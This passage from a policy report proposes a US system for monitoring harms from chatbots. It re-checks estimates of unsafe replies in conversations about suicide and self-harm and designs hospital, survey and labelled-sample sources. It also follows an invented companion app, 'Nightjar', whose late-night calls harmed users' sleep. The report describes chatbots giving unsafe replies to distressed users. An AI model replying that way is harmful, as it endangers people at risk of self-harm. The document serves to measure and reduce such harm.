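Analysts can also build a national total from published figures, as Mengesha and colleagues did for US conversations about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Their estimate of unsafe conversations, those with a bad reply, rose from 2.4 million in 2024 to 4 million in 2025, while exposure rose from 4 million to 12 million. The rate therefore changed by a factor of:

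(4 / 12) / (2.4 / 4) = 0.33 / 0.60 ≈ 0.56

That is a fall of 44%. The paper gives almost the same ratio, 0.55, but prints the fraction inverted, as 3/1.7, which would be an increase.

The user count behind these totals is too high. The team multiplied ChatGPT's weekly users by 18%, the share who live in the United States, then divided by ChatGPT's share of web traffic to AI services. This gave 34 million weekly US users of all chatbots in January 2024 and 243 million in December 2025.

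Survey data imply far fewer weekly users in the US. About half of US adults used chatbots in February 2026, and Pew Research Center's *About a quarter of U.S. adults use chatbots daily* (2026) shows that half of those users used them several times a week or less. Of about 270 million adults, then, about 130 million used a chatbot, and fewer used one every week. Even if all of the roughly 25 million Americans aged 12 to 17 also used one, the total would be less than 160 million.

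Double counting probably explains part of the gap. In the same survey, Gottfried and colleagues found that 44% of adults used ChatGPT and about a quarter used Gemini, so many people must use both. Dividing by ChatGPT's share of traffic counts those people more than once. But even before that step, the ChatGPT figure of 153 million (18% of 850 million) looks too high, because 44% of adults is about 119 million. Some people may have several accounts, and the 18% may be wrong.

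The team then assumed that 0.15% of all these users sought support over suicidal thoughts each week. This is OpenAI's October 2025 figure for ChatGPT. The team applied it to every chatbot, although users of a companion app may confide in it more often than people who use ChatGPT for work. The team also applied the figure to every week of two years and treated a share of users as a count of conversations.

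None of this affects the 44% fall much, because an error in the number of conversations cancels out when analysts divide unsafe conversations by all conversations. The fall depends almost entirely on the assumed share of unsafe replies, which was 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October. The team derived these shares from OpenAI's tests on deliberately difficult conversations, which do not measure how often ChatGPT gives bad replies in ordinary use.

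The table shows how the results change under other assumptions, if use grew steadily through 2025:

| Assumption | Unsafe share in 2025 | Change in rate since 2024 | Unsafe conversations in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 33% | −44% | 4 million |
| Half as many users in both years | 33% | −44% | 2 million |
| Other companies' chatbots, with 40% of use, did not improve | 44% | −27% | 5.3 million |
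| From October, 52% fewer unsafe replies than in 2024 | 41% | −32% | 4.9 million |

The last row uses a test in which clinicians compared OpenAI's October model with GPT-4o on difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm. They found 52% fewer undesired answers from the October model, which would reduce a 60% unsafe share to 29%, not 8%.

The rate falls in every row, and OpenAI estimates that the rate in real ChatGPT traffic fell by 65%. The decline is therefore more believable than the totals. The 4 million figure could easily be wrong by a factor of two or more, and no regulator should use it as a baseline. A labelled random sample from each large company would replace the weakest assumptions.

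### What each source does

A complete system for the United States could have six parts:

| Source | Main purpose | Size | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public reporting form and incident lists | Detect new kinds of harm | Open to everyone | Reviewed weekly, published quarterly |
| Questions in hospitals | Estimate crises and injuries that reach hospital | 100 random hospitals | Quarterly |
| Labelled conversations | Estimate unsafe replies and signs of distress | 10,000 users per company per quarter | Quarterly |
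| Panel survey | Estimate chatbot use and milder harms | 25,000 adults and 5,000 teenagers, twice a year | Twice a year |
| Examination of devices after suicides | Estimate deaths that followed harmful conversations | 1,000 random deaths a year | Yearly |
| Follow-back interviews | Explain how a harm happened | 300 a year | Yearly, or sooner during an investigation |

Reading the conversations would take the most labour. At five minutes per user, five companies would need about 17,000 hours of reading a year, the work of roughly ten full-time readers. The teenage sample is large enough to measure a harm that affects 1 in 100 teenagers, but not one that affects 1 in 1,000.

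Half of the interviews should follow up reports and half cases from the hospital sample. At CPSC's completion rates, investigators would have to select about 200 reports and 1,400 hospital cases to complete 150 interviews from each.

Quarterly results should come out on fixed dates, about six weeks after the quarter ends, so that nobody can delay bad news. The report counts will need later revisions. For self-driving incidents in the AI Incident Database, Abraham and colleagues found an average delay of 170 days before an incident was recorded. If chatbot reports took as long, many of the harms from January to March would still be missing in May.

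The monitor should never publish a count of reports without the matching estimate from a sample. Abraham and colleagues describe how a blog post from the AI Incident Database called deepfake fraud "a default business model", and four days later a *Guardian* headline attributed a similar claim to a "study". People could just as quickly mistake a bare count of chatbot reports for a national harm rate.

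### When the sources disagree

If voluntary reports of self-harm double but the hospital estimate stays level, analysts should rely on the hospital estimate for how common the harm is, provided that staff asked the same share of patients as before. Analysts should still read the new reports, which may describe a kind of harm that the hospital questions don't cover.

A survey might imply that chatbots sent 100,000 people to hospital when the hospital sample suggests 5,000. The hospital figure is better, because a few mistaken answers in a survey can outnumber the true cases. The survey is better for estimating how many people use chatbots, because the companies' totals count someone with three accounts three times. The companies have better figures on the number and length of conversations.

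A company's labelled sample might show fewer unsafe replies while hospital cases rise. Both trends can be real if more people are using the chatbot, or if the harm comes from something the reviewers don't label, such as people talking to the chatbot all night. When the two sources disagree like this, investigators should interview patients before anyone changes the estimates.

Averaging two sources rarely helps. Suppose the hospital sample gives an estimate of 2,000 cases with a standard error of 537, and the survey gives 4,000 with a standard error of 2,000. The usual method weights each estimate by one divided by its squared standard error, which gives a combined estimate of about 2,130 with a standard error of 519. Adding the survey barely improves the precision, and any false reports in it now distort the combined estimate. Publishing the two estimates side by side and investigating the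 gap is better.

None of these counts can establish that a chatbot caused the harm, which takes a comparison such as a staggered product change.

### From an alarm to a decision

Staff need written rules for deciding which reports to investigate, because otherwise they will tend to investigate whatever is in the news. These deadlines are a starting point:

1. **Trigger.** An investigation starts after any credible report of a death, or when one chatbot has at least three separate reports of the same harm and a reporting ratio of at least 2. The ratio must also pass a sequential test.
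2. **Within two days,** a reviewer merges duplicates and contacts the people who sent the reports.
3. **Within two weeks,** an analyst compares the reports that arrived before and after any publicity. The company supplies the dates of recent product changes.
4. **Within six weeks,** investigators interview the people affected and look for the same harm in the latest hospital and company samples.
5. **Within three months,** a panel of clinicians, statisticians and engineers closes the case, keeps it under watch or declares the harm supported by evidence. It publishes its reasons.

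If a company's staff can reproduce a reply that might kill someone, the company should fix the chatbot immediately, without waiting for this process, and save the faulty version for investigators.

An expert panel is slower than an automatic threshold and can be wrong, but Abraham and colleagues found that statistical models can't replace such a panel. The panel should publish any dissenting opinions and later compare its decisions with the sample estimates.

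### One invented harm through a year

Suppose a companion app called Nightjar has 2 million weekly users in the United States. In mid-January, the company adds a feature that lets the chatbot call users late at night. For the first eight weeks, only a random half of accounts have it.

By the end of February, the monitor has received 200 reports about Nightjar, nine of which describe mania after several nights with little sleep. A reviewer finds that two of the nine came from the wife and sister of the same man and merges them. Such cases now make up eight of 199 Nightjar reports (4%), compared with 40 of 4,000 reports about other chatbots (1%). The ratio is 4, and no newspaper has mentioned the problem, so an investigation begins.

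In March, investigators interview six of the eight people. Five describe weeks of late-night calls before they became ill. The monitor also asks the company for random samples of 5,000 users with the feature and 5,000 without it. In the first group, 150 talked to Nightjar between 2 a.m. and 5 a.m. on most nights, compared with 50 in the second. Because the company assigned the feature at random, the feature almost certainly caused the difference. This is good evidence that the calls kept people awake, but it doesn't yet show that they caused mania.

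A newspaper covers the story in April, and the number of voluntary reports rises sharply. In mid-May, the hospital results for January to March arrive, showing 12 cases of mania among Nightjar users, up from four in the previous quarter. Both numbers are below the 20 cases that CPSC requires for a reliable estimate. The panel still declares the harm supported, because the interviews, the random comparison and the known link between lost sleep and mania all support the same conclusion. The company turns the feature off that week.

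| | Oct–Dec | Jan–Mar | Apr–Jun | Jul–Sep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports of mania | 1 | 8 | 120 | 90 |
| Cases in the hospital sample | 4 | 12 | 10 | 4 |
| National hospital estimate | 200 | 600 | 500 | 200 |

The hospital sample shows no increase in the spring, and cases return to their earlier level after the feature disappears. An analyst with only the voluntary reports would conclude that the harm grew 15-fold in the spring and was still widespread in September.

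The July survey includes about 185 Nightjar users, and 37 of them remember calls disturbing their sleep. That is 20%, or about 400,000 people nationally, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 280,000 to 520,000. Most of these people never became ill, and few would have reported anything.

In December, the monitor estimates how many hospital visits the feature may have caused. The sample had 22 cases in the two quarters when the feature was available and eight in the other two. The 14 extra cases represent about 700 visits (14 × 50). If the cases were independent, the confidence interval would run from about 160 to 1,240. But cases cluster in certain hospitals, and allowing for this could widen the interval enough to include zero. The monitor therefore publishes the 700 as a rough estimate and explains that the evidence against the feature comes mainly from the random comparison and the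 interviews.

### Who should run it

The office that runs the system should be separate from the regulator that punishes companies. After reviewing nine industries, Wei and Heim conclude that one reporting system rarely serves both learning and punishment well, because people who fear a fine are less willing to report. Regulators may also avoid asking for reports that could make them look bad. Wei and Heim point to NASA's confidential reporting system for aviation and to the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents but has no power to regulate. Companies cooperate with the board partly because it gives them access to information about the accident.

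Separating the office that collects reports from the regulator has a drawback, because an office without legal powers can't force OpenAI to supply a random sample. The law could require companies to provide one, and the regulator could enforce that requirement. Separation isn't essential in every field. The FDA regulates vaccines and also helps run VAERS, which has still revealed real side effects.

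Companies should keep their own reporting buttons, because a user in distress is more likely to press one in the app than to search for a government website. They should forward every report of harm to the monitor within a few days. Wei and Heim note that some AI developers have no channel for such reports, and that existing forms don't always include a question about what harm occurred.

Funding can threaten independence as much as politics can. Dai and colleagues mention UberCheats, a browser extension that won praise for checking a company's algorithm but no longer exists. Government funding isn't necessarily safer, since the CDC's All Injury Program ended in 2025. A levy on large AI companies, proportional to their number of users and fixed by law for five years at a time, would be harder to cut after an embarrassing result. The companies should see each publication a few days early to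 point out factual errors, but they should not be able to delay it.

### Signs that the system is failing

An outside auditor should check the system every year. Any of these signs would be a reason to distrust the results:

- **Alarms follow the news.** If nearly every investigation begins after a newspaper story, the form is not detecting anything new.
- **Hospital staff ask fewer patients.** If the share falls from 80% to 50%, the estimate depends heavily on assumptions about the patients they missed.
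- **One hospital or clinician supplies most of the cases.** The estimate may then reflect one person's interest in chatbots.
- **Some groups never report.** A form that receives almost nothing in Spanish is probably missing Spanish speakers who come to harm.
- **Test accounts disappear from a company's sample.** The company may be leaving out real users too.
- **A rate jumps when the form, the software or the case definition changes.** Without a period in which both versions run together, nobody can tell whether the harm changed.
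- **Investigations stay open past their deadline.** The monitor may have too few staff, or a company may be withholding data.
- **The panel never closes a case as a false alarm.** With hundreds of comparisons a week, some alarms must be false.
- **Interviewers keep finding cases that the samples missed.** The hospital questions or the reviewers' labels no longer cover the ways in which chatbots harm people.
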